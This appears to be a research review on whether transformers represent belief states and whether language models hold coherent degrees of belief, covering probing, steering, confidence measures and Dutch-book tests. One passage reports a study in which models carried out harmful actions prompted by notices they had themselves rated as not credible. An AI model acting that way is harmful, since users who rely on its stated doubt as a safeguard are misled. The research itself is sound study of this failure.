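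Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built this case by combining the outputs of five hidden processes, three of them versions of Mess3, into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in a token indicated that it had five parts. Capturing 95% of the variation in the residual stream took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The predicted number was 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint belief. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the stream. The network had 120 dimensions, and networks with 480, enough for the full joint belief, gave similar results.

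The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. If an observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the five variables should depend on one another, so keeping them separate loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded to recover the lost information. This suggests that training favours separate beliefs even where they predict worse. In these processes, however, each belief corresponds to a unique prediction for that process's part of the next token, so the experiment cannot show whether the networks represent beliefs or only next-token predictions.

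A transformer can also represent separate beliefs about variables that influence each other, if the influence passes through visible tokens. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two simple automata, called agents, that take turns, with each one's output becoming the other's next input. A transformer trained on the whole exchange represented a separate belief about each agent, with an R² of at least 0.992. In another set of processes, hiding one agent's outputs raised the number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variation from 16 to 27 or 28 on average. The network needed a more complicated representation because the influence no longer passed through visible tokens.

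### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

In both of their papers, Shai and colleagues only read the residual stream. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) took the network from the original Mess3 experiment and tried to change its predictions by moving its activations from one belief to another. They compared three ways of finding the directions to move along. Ordinary regression was the method used in the original experiment, ridge regression penalises large weights, and distributed alignment search looks directly for directions that change the output in the right way.

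| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe read the belief best by far, and steering with it had virtually no effect. The reason is in how regression sets its weights. Along each independent direction of variation, the weight is

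weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty, which is zero for ordinary regression. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, a minute correlation with the belief produces an enormous weight. One direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weights, and the network made no use of it. Testing the probe on new inputs does not reveal the problem either, since on held-out sequences it still read the belief about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe.

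So the original probe missed the representation that drives the network's predictions. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect on steering. This favours the ridge probe somewhat, but they chose from only about a dozen candidates, all fitted only to read the belief. Because the process here is Mess3, the directions that work for steering could equally well represent the next-token probabilities.

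Ehrlich and colleagues had the same problem with inverted probes, so they fitted a regression from beliefs to activations instead. They used it to replace the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. In the pair of agents described above, this moved the output about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. Intermediate beliefs gave intermediate predictions. The method worked much less well when one agent was a process called the simple nonunifilar source. In the worst case, it moved the output away from the target by 41% of the distance between them, and the researchers don't know why. They made their edits in the last layer, just before the network computes its output, so the results show that the output depends on this representation, but they don't show that any earlier computation depends on it.

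A high R² is weak evidence even that training produced the belief representation. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the two agents' roles, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before the network had any training. An untrained network retains information about its input tokens, and for short sequences a probe can compute much of the belief from it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore proposes a benchmark that includes an untrained transformer as a baseline. The benchmark also requires that the proposed states follow the expected transitions on new data, and that changing a state has the specific effect predicted for it.

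### Pretrained language models

All of these networks were trained on data from the same process that researchers then looked for in them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead took six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them sequences from 40 hidden Markov models with no further training. The models had to learn each process from a prompt of 20,000 letters, and their predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000.

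From then on, probes could recover the ideal belief state from the residual stream, with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. R² was very low for shuffled beliefs. In three of the four families of processes, all except Mess3, the belief state contains more information than the next-token probabilities. In two of these, the probes did better than any linear fit from those probabilities could. In the third, Arch, the probes in most models clearly did so for only about half the versions tested. The outputs were less impressive, with Qwen3.5-9B typically predicting about as well as an ideal predictor that saw only the last three to five letters.

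Balcells and colleagues also changed the belief at the last ten positions, using a regression from beliefs to activations. In the later layers, this shifted the models' predictions to those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. This is the best evidence so far that language models use something like a belief state. However, the edits may work only through the part of the belief that determines the next token. When the rest of the belief was changed separately, later layers carried the change, but the researchers could not establish whether it affected predictions further ahead.

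A list of Fs and Qs is very different from ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a hidden variable to text. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Jerpelea steered Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, along one of eight unrelated features at each token as it wrote documents. Jerpelea arranged the features in a ring, and at each token the active feature stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours.

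Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on about 102 million tokens of this text. A ridge probe predicted the ideal belief from its activations with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active feature 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew Gemma's exact probabilities. A second network, trained on text in which the active feature could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first network's score therefore comes from recognising the features in recent text, and only about 0.08 from having learned the ring. The average activations for the eight features are better evidence that it learned the ring, because the true circular order fitted them best of the 2,520 possible. Jerpelea did not alter any activations, so it is unknown whether the network uses the belief.

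Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for naturally occurring belief states in a pretrained model reading ordinary web text. Levinson grouped the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidate groups whose combined activity filled a simplex. A simplex can also appear without any mixture of states, when several features each respond to a different context. The main test was therefore whether position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed, and none of three groups of randomly chosen features did.

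With only three random groups, that contrast is weak. If the five passes had fallen among the 16 groups by chance, there would still have been a 29% chance that all three random groups failed. Two of the three also contained far more features than any candidate, which makes the best single feature harder to beat. Steering did not clearly separate the candidates from the random groups either. Steered text matched its target 42% of the time for the most promising candidate, which seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, and 36% of the time for one random group.

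Levinson calls these findings preliminary. A firmer test would need ordinary text with reliable labels for the hidden variable, so that researchers could calculate what an ideal observer would believe. The toy results could not carry over unchanged, because a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than any residual stream has, as Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024. A language model could hold at most a compressed version. One way to compress it would be to keep a separate belief about each variable, but nobody has shown that language models do this with ordinary text.

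## Whether a language model has degrees of belief

For a hidden Markov model, researchers can calculate what an ideal observer would believe and look for that belief inside a network. No such calculation exists for an ordinary claim like "the Nile is longer than the Amazon". Researchers still report language models' confidence in such claims, and they get the figure in five main ways.

A language model that reads "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?" might assign a probability of 60% to "Yes" as the next token, 20% to "No" and 20% to all other tokens combined.

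| Measure | How researchers get it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | Rescale "Yes" and "No" so that they sum to one | 75% |
| Frequency over repeated samples | Ask many times at temperature 0.5 and count the yes and no answers | 90% |
| Stated number | Ask the model for a percentage | 80% |
| Value read by a probe | Train a simple model to tell true from false statements by their activations | 65% |
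| Odds at which the model acts | Offer bets: it accepts even money but won't risk $2 to win $1 | 50–67% |

The 75% and the 90% come from the same scores at different temperatures. Halving the temperature squares the odds, raising them from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. The stated 80% comes from a different prompt and can't be calculated from the probability of "Yes". The probe's figure depends on the statements that researchers trained it on. A bet that risks $2 to win $1 makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above two thirds.

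### Keeling and Street's three claims

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers who call a model "80% confident" generally mean it literally. The paper also argues that it is plausible, but not established, that models have degrees of belief, and that even if they do, current methods may fail to detect them.

Keeling and Street defend the literal reading by ruling out two others. Researchers must mean more than next-token probabilities, since they attribute confidence in claims about the world and not only about which word comes next. They also want more than usefully calibrated numbers, since several say they want honest models and point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This was a fair description of the field in 2024 but fits some recent work less well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026),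 in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do not assume that a reported probability is the model's true belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask only whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do.

Language models may have credences because credences might best explain what the models can do. In 2024, the main evidence was that probes could predict from a model's internal states whether a sentence was true. Keeling and Street answered that a probe would also succeed if those states were desires that happened to correlate with truth. Even if the states represented sentences as true or false in the way beliefs do, they would not have to come in degrees. There was also little evidence about behaviour, which credences are supposed to help explain. Later experiments on betting and declining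 to answer address this gap.

They also doubt the methods for measuring credence. A model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so a single report can be off by chance. Answer frequencies depend on the user's choice of temperature and other sampling settings. Token probabilities are hard to convert into a credence. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so their probabilities should count, while those of irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" should not. But if a model assigns 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two into one number. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

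These objections refute the idea that any one measure is the credence, but they are much weaker against treating each measure as an imperfect indicator of it. Random errors average out over repeated reports, and researchers can vary the wording to see how much it affects the reports. They also need evidence that the different measures respond to the same thing.

### Whether coherence norms apply

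Hofweber and colleagues propose the kind of formula that Keeling and Street reject:

credence in p = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

Both probabilities are for replies to the question "Is it the case that p?", and assent includes every plain way of saying yes. Hofweber and colleagues exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure" because these comment on the model's own confidence. Excluding them makes the formula usable but also discards the words a model would normally use to express doubt. They also accept that the formula would not work for a model that lies.

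They then ask whether these credences ought to obey the rules of probability. They argue that the rules apply after training for truthfulness, but not after pretraining alone. Their reason is that a belief, unlike an act of imagination, is defective if it is false. A network's internal states can therefore be beliefs only if their function is to be true, and training for truthfulness can give them that function.

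The argument that a reasoner aiming at accuracy should follow the rules of probability relies on a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce. He showed that every set of credences that breaks these rules has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts are. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6. If the claim is true, the squared errors sum to 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if it is false they sum to 0.65. Coherent credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower these totals to 0.405 and 0.605.

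Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward answers they wrongly believe to be true. A stronger reply is that rewarding true answers differs from rewarding accurate credences. Suppose a claim is 70% likely to be true, and a model earns one point for each correct answer. If the model says "yes" with probability q, it earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) points on average, which is highest when q is 1. The formula would then give it a credence of 100%, although the accurate credence is 70%. Such a model might still obey the rules of probability, but its training would not have aimed at accurate credences, and Joyce's argument depends on that aim.

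The reply does not cover every kind of training. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model to state probabilities and gave it a reward of 1 − (p̂ − p*)², where p̂ was the probability it stated and p* was the correct one. This rewards accurate credences, so the argument applies much more plausibly to the numbers this model states than to its probability of saying "yes".

Even where the norms apply, it is hard to tell whether a model is failing to meet them. When a model gives two inconsistent answers, it may be failing to be truthful or accurately reproducing inconsistencies in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by training models from scratch on text whose inconsistency researchers control.

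### Signals of uncertainty inside a model

An early way to test what a model "knows" was to ask it to judge its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed models a question with an answer and asked whether the answer was correct, with "(a) Yes" and "(b) No" as the options. They measured the model's confidence as the probability of (a) divided by the total probability of both options. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, cite this work among the evidence that token probabilities can be well calibrated for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

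Results with later models have been less encouraging. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a token measure largely based on the same prompt. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 43 percentage points, compared with 13 when the models stated their confidence as a number. Post-training can make token probabilities too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to divide GPT-4o's scores by 4.1 to calibrate them. With only two possible answers, that would lower a probability of 99% to 75%.

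Models also tend to overestimate their chances of succeeding at a task before they start it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports this for every model tested, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Claude models.

**Semantic entropy.** A model may be unsure how to word an answer but sure of its meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, separates the two by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same. As *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) defines it,

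H = −Σ q log₂ q

where q is the share of answers in each group. If three of five answers name Paris in different words and two name Lyon, H is 0.97 bits. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 2.32 if all five differed.

A model that makes the same mistake every time also scores 0, which limits the method's use on strong models, at least for some questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when researchers repeated a question that was neither ambiguous nor a matter of indifference. Models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often contradicted themselves.

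Stolfo and colleagues (2024) identified neurons in the last layer that regulate a language model's confidence through the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its token scores. Changing the scale stretches or shrinks all the scores together, much as temperature does, so it can make the model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks highest. This explains how a model could adjust its confidence, but not how it determines how confident to be.

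Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked for that earlier step in the open model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model trivia questions with its own answers, then asked how confident it was. The model could work out its confidence when asked, or work it out while reading the answer and store it for later. The evidence favours the second explanation. Steering the activations at the line break after the answer changed the stated confidence, even though the request came later in the prompt. Steering the activations at the next token had no effect. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence.

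A probe on these stored activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. The researchers conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of its answer than these measures capture. But stated confidence was slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, stated confidence was higher for the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the average token probability. Some of the extra information may therefore be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

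**Declining to answer.** The other study by Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use such signals. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with the option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 69%, up from 64%. Its earlier token probabilities predicted which questions it would decline much better than question difficulty did. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though stated confidence was a poorer guide to correctness than token probability and the two correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4.

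The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B. Steering it towards low confidence made it decline 66.5% of the time, and steering it towards high confidence cut this to 7%. They present this as causal evidence that the model uses its confidence. However, they found the steering direction by comparing cases where the best answer was far more probable than the option to decline with cases where the two were close, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to decline for any reason. The predictions from the first round are better evidence, because the model could not yet decline when the researchers measured its confidence.

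### When actions and stated confidence disagree

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance, and a market sells a "yes" ticket for 75 cents and a "no" ticket for 25 cents. The winning ticket pays $1. The model should buy "no", which costs 25 cents and has a 40% chance of paying out. Pal and colleagues had models bet on real forecasting questions in a market like this. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at the market's prices more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

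Most of these models could do the calculation, since all but one always picked the right side when the bet was on a fair coin. Deference to the market might explain small bets, but not bets on the wrong side. A model that moved from 60% towards the market's 75% would still be below 75%, so "no" would still be the better buy. The bets also weren't random, since each model mostly bet in the same direction when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule. The bets apparently followed something stable that the confidence measures did not capture.

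The same models could also search for an answer, and they tended to do so more when their confidence was low. The relationship was moderate, however, and it was absent for some combinations of model and measure. Good calibration hardly predicted consistent behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments.

Smolin and Wilder found much closer agreement in newer models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions, and then fitted a single hidden number z between 0 and 1. The chance of choosing an action followed

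log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z

with β above zero, so that a higher z always made the action more likely. For the most capable models, z inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well. It ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

Smolin and Wilder ran a harder test that partly answers the objection that z only ranks the cases, for example by how ill the patients look. They fitted the formula in two areas and predicted decisions in the third, using the probability threshold for acting given in the instructions. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, but became much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models also often acted only at a higher probability when the researchers presented the same decision as a bet.

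Reasoning makes it harder to say whose belief is being measured. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and state a probability each time, about half of the variation between answers depended on which chain of thought preceded the answer. A measure taken before a model reasons may therefore differ from the belief the model acts on afterwards.

Sun and colleagues distinguish between having poor beliefs and using beliefs poorly. Suppose a disease has a 30% probability, and missing it means a loss of 8 while a false alarm means a loss of 2. Treatment is then worthwhile if the probability is above 20%. A model that reports 10% and withholds treatment has made a sensible choice from a wrong belief, while one that reports 30% and withholds treatment has the right belief but fails to act on it. In simple problems, GPT-5.5 with moderate reasoning made no errors of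 either kind that increased its losses. With reasoning switched off, it often chose badly given the beliefs it reported. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, it picked the better action only 87% to 90% of the time.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar failure when errors carried severe penalties. Models could often state their uncertainty accurately, but they acted as if there were almost no penalty for mistakes. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), five models rated the credibility of false notices and were then asked to act on them. When they had rated a notice 3 or lower out of 7, they still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Asking for the rating could itself make the action less likely, so the danger may be greater in ordinary use. The ratings may still have been sincere, since a model may comply with a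 request that rests on a claim it doubts, but the result is the same for a user who relies on stated doubt as a safeguard.

Training can also improve stated beliefs and decisions separately. When Sun and colleagues rewarded the open model Qwen3-8B only for accurate probabilities, its decisions improved much less than its probabilities. When they rewarded it only for good decisions, its stated probabilities hardly improved. Rewarding it for both improved its probabilities and its decisions. The model also made better decisions when it stated its probability first and could still see that number as it chose.

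## Whether models' probability judgments are consistent

People who rely on a model's stated probabilities need them to be consistent with one another, even if those probabilities are not the model's degrees of belief. For a claim and its negation, anyone can check whether the two probabilities sum to 1. A larger set of related claims can contain many small contradictions, and it is less obvious how to measure them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, do so by calculating how much money a trader could make from them.

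### Betting against a model

The method builds on another theorem by de Finetti, published in 1937. The theorem treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and assumes that anyone can buy or sell tickets at these prices. The probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. De Finetti proved that, for any finite set of events, the probabilities are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book, which is a combination of bets that makes a profit in every outcome. One direction is simple, because if a distribution agrees with all the prices, every bet has an expected profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can be a Dutch book.

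In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a language model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return the next day would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. If tickets paying $1 were priced at these probabilities, a trader could buy one on each part for 78.33 cents in total and sell one on the whole range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in the range, the trader collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on the ticket sold. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. The trader keeps about 3.3 cents either way, a profit of 0.011 per unit staked when each ticket counts as a $1 stake.

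To find the best trade among many events, Andrews and Sarkar solve

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a sale. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve routinely. The profit also equals the smallest amount that each probability must be allowed to move, up or down, for them all to become coherent. In the example, 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 are coherent (apart from rounding), and each differs from the model's answer by 0.0111.

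Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Alone or combined, these ranges give 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. Of the 365,100 answers, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that they also used to test other ways of asking.

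The average profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Making Mistral's answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Accuracy hardly varied, with Brier scores (the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. Even so, the models ranked in much the same order on coherence and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer models among the 15 tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may explain part of the difference.

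Logical links between events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The probability that stock A lands in a given range must equal the sum of the probabilities that it lands there while stock B lands in each of B's four ranges. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events that contained such a sum with sets of eight that did not. The average profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

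The researchers also tested adding a short, irrelevant note from the user to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, by as much as tenfold. The largest increases came from an expression of optimism and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If the gut-feeling note pulls the answers for both an event and its complement towards 70%, they will add up to more than one.

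When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. The model can therefore answer these questions coherently, but it usually doesn't when they are asked separately, as different users would ask them. Chance explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

### The law of total probability

Many questions depend on something that a model has to infer. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models handle such questions consistently, using the law of total probability:

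P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

The sum runs over the possible values z of the unknown. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each newspaper is either careful or careless. Given the track records in the prompt, one newspaper, the Gazette, has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if the Gazette is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

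Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer for P(X) with the value its other answers implied. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)]. If the direct answer was 35% and the other answers implied 30.7%, the residual would be about 0.2.

A model might fail this test only because its answers vary with the wording, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Residuals that scatter around zero across wordings indicate rewording noise, while residuals that stay away from zero under every wording indicate persistent incoherence. To estimate the persistent part, Potash averaged each residual over the three wordings and took the mean of the squared averages. Averaging over three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that third before taking the square root.

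| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

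For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and implied answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same mean residual, but averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's residual and much less of Gemini's. The estimates of persistent incoherence are imprecise because they come from only 83 cases, but they are clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. In most models, the persistent errors went in different directions on different items, so no fixed correction would remove them.

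All the models were nearly exact on the simplest items, which stated every number. They did worst on claims with several connected parts, where the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words. The mean residual on these items was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

Longer reasoning did not predict coherence. Each model answered three wordings of the same question, and when one wording led it to reason for longer, its residual was not reliably smaller or larger. This held for all seven models. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but they differ from the others in many ways, so comparing across models gives weaker evidence about the effect of length. The within-model result covers only natural variation in length at one setting, and turning reasoning off might still make a difference.

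### The Bayesian Sampler

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the incoherence of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models resembled that of people. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of them is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

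In people, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms average about zero. Sums with one extra plus term are positive, and those with two extra are about twice as high. The four models showed the same pattern, though the larger model in each family deviated less.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. According to this theory, people have coherent underlying beliefs but cannot read them off directly. To judge a probability, a person draws N samples from memory or imagination and counts how many fit. Because a small sample can mislead, the person combines the count with a prior centred on 50%. If θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average report is

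N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With eight samples and β = 1, the average report is 0.8θ + 0.1, the same rule as in the drug trial. Suppose the underlying probabilities of "A", "B and not A" and "A or B" are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. These are coherent, because the first two minus the third equals zero. The average reports are 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58, which give 0.10 instead. Every report contains the same added 0.1, which cancels only if equal numbers of terms are added and subtracted, and here two are added and one is subtracted.

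A rival theory makes almost the same predictions. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts propose that people make random errors in reading their samples. If a person misreads one sample in ten, the average report is again 0.8θ + 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data do not distinguish between the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because it fits the view that next-token prediction involves implicit Bayesian inference. They also note that answering 50% to everything would produce the same kind of deviations, so the sums mainly show that reports are pulled towards 50%.

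Later results fit the two theories less well. Both predict that the average reports for an event and its complement add up to one, since 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 sum to one. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday scenarios. For 14 models, the two probabilities added up to more than 100%, by 4 to 17 percentage points on average. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they fell short of 100% by 5 and 8 points, respectively.

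Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its probabilities for success and failure total more than 100%, and pessimistic if they total less, but the total can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that gives success 60% and failure 50% gets the same score as one that gives success 50% and failure 60%. The scores show that a pull towards the middle can't be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues got mixed results on questions where exactly one of three labels applied. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, overestimated the probability of single labels by 0.047 on average and underestimated that of "Y or Z" statements by 0.043, which fits a pull towards the middle. But when the question said "not X" instead of "Y or Z", Jev's average was almost exactly right. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the direction of the error depended on how its probabilities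 were obtained. Its token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.26 less than one on average, and "no" was the more likely answer to both in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote its probabilities out as numbers, they added up to slightly more than one. A theory of how a model samples from its beliefs would also have to explain why the wording of the question and the form of the answer matter this much.

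### The conjunction fallacy

The most famous incoherence in people's probability judgments is the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who fitted the stereotype of a feminist. People thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

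Early language models often made this mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), GPT-3.5 chose the conjunction 18 times out of 20 on a similar problem, while people chose it 10 times out of 20. However, a model may have read about the Linda problem in training, so its answer may depend more on familiar words than on probability. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites an experiment in which disguising those words reduced the errors.

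In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used questions from an election study rather than the Linda problem. Shortly before the 2020 election, Americans had judged how likely Biden and Trump were to win various states and combinations of states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions once for each of 553 participants, each time with instructions to play someone of the same age, sex, education and home state and to answer intuitively.

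People committed the conjunction fallacy in 58.5% of their judgments of conjunctions, and GPT-5 in 18.8%. In 37% of the human cases, people rated the conjunction above both of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did. GPT-5's rate fell further, to 12.9%, in a version about the 2028 election, so its knowledge of the 2020 result does not explain why its rate was lower than people's. Other recent models also do fairly well. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral on 50 items and found violation rates of 0% to 10%.

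Small random errors may cause some of these fallacies, as Costello and Watts argue they do in people. If Trump is almost certain to win Missouri, then "Trump wins Missouri and Ohio" is nearly as likely as "Trump wins Ohio", and an error of one point can put them in the wrong order. Imannezhad and colleagues counted any excess, however small, as a fallacy. An error of this size would rarely also lift the conjunction above the estimate for Missouri, which could explain why GPT-5 almost never rated a conjunction above both parts. The researchers doubt that noise explains GPT-5's errors, and compare them to an early "quantum" model of human judgment, in which thinking about the more likely event first makes the other seem more probable. They acknowledge that GPT-5's low error rates make this hard to test.

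GPT-5's probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's were off by 25 percentage points on average. But GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so when it judged the second candidate in a state, it could always see its answer for the first and needed only to subtract it from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues expect this memory made little difference, but they did not test it. Andrews and Sarkar's results with GPT-OSS-120B suggest it could make a large difference.

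### Coherence as evidence of accuracy

If a model's stated probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong. The correct probabilities are coherent, so if Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.2, at least one stated probability must be off by 0.2 or more, though the measure does not show which one.

Incoherence is a useful warning of error when nobody knows the right answer. In every model that Potash tested, direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had errors two to five times as large as those with a residual of 0.1 or less. Incoherence is less useful for choosing a better answer. When the residual was above 0.5, the value implied by a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

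Coherence is much weaker evidence that answers are right, since a forecaster can be coherent and badly wrong, like Anna with her rain forecasts. The practical question is whether more coherent models tend to be more accurate, particularly on forecasts that can't be checked for years.

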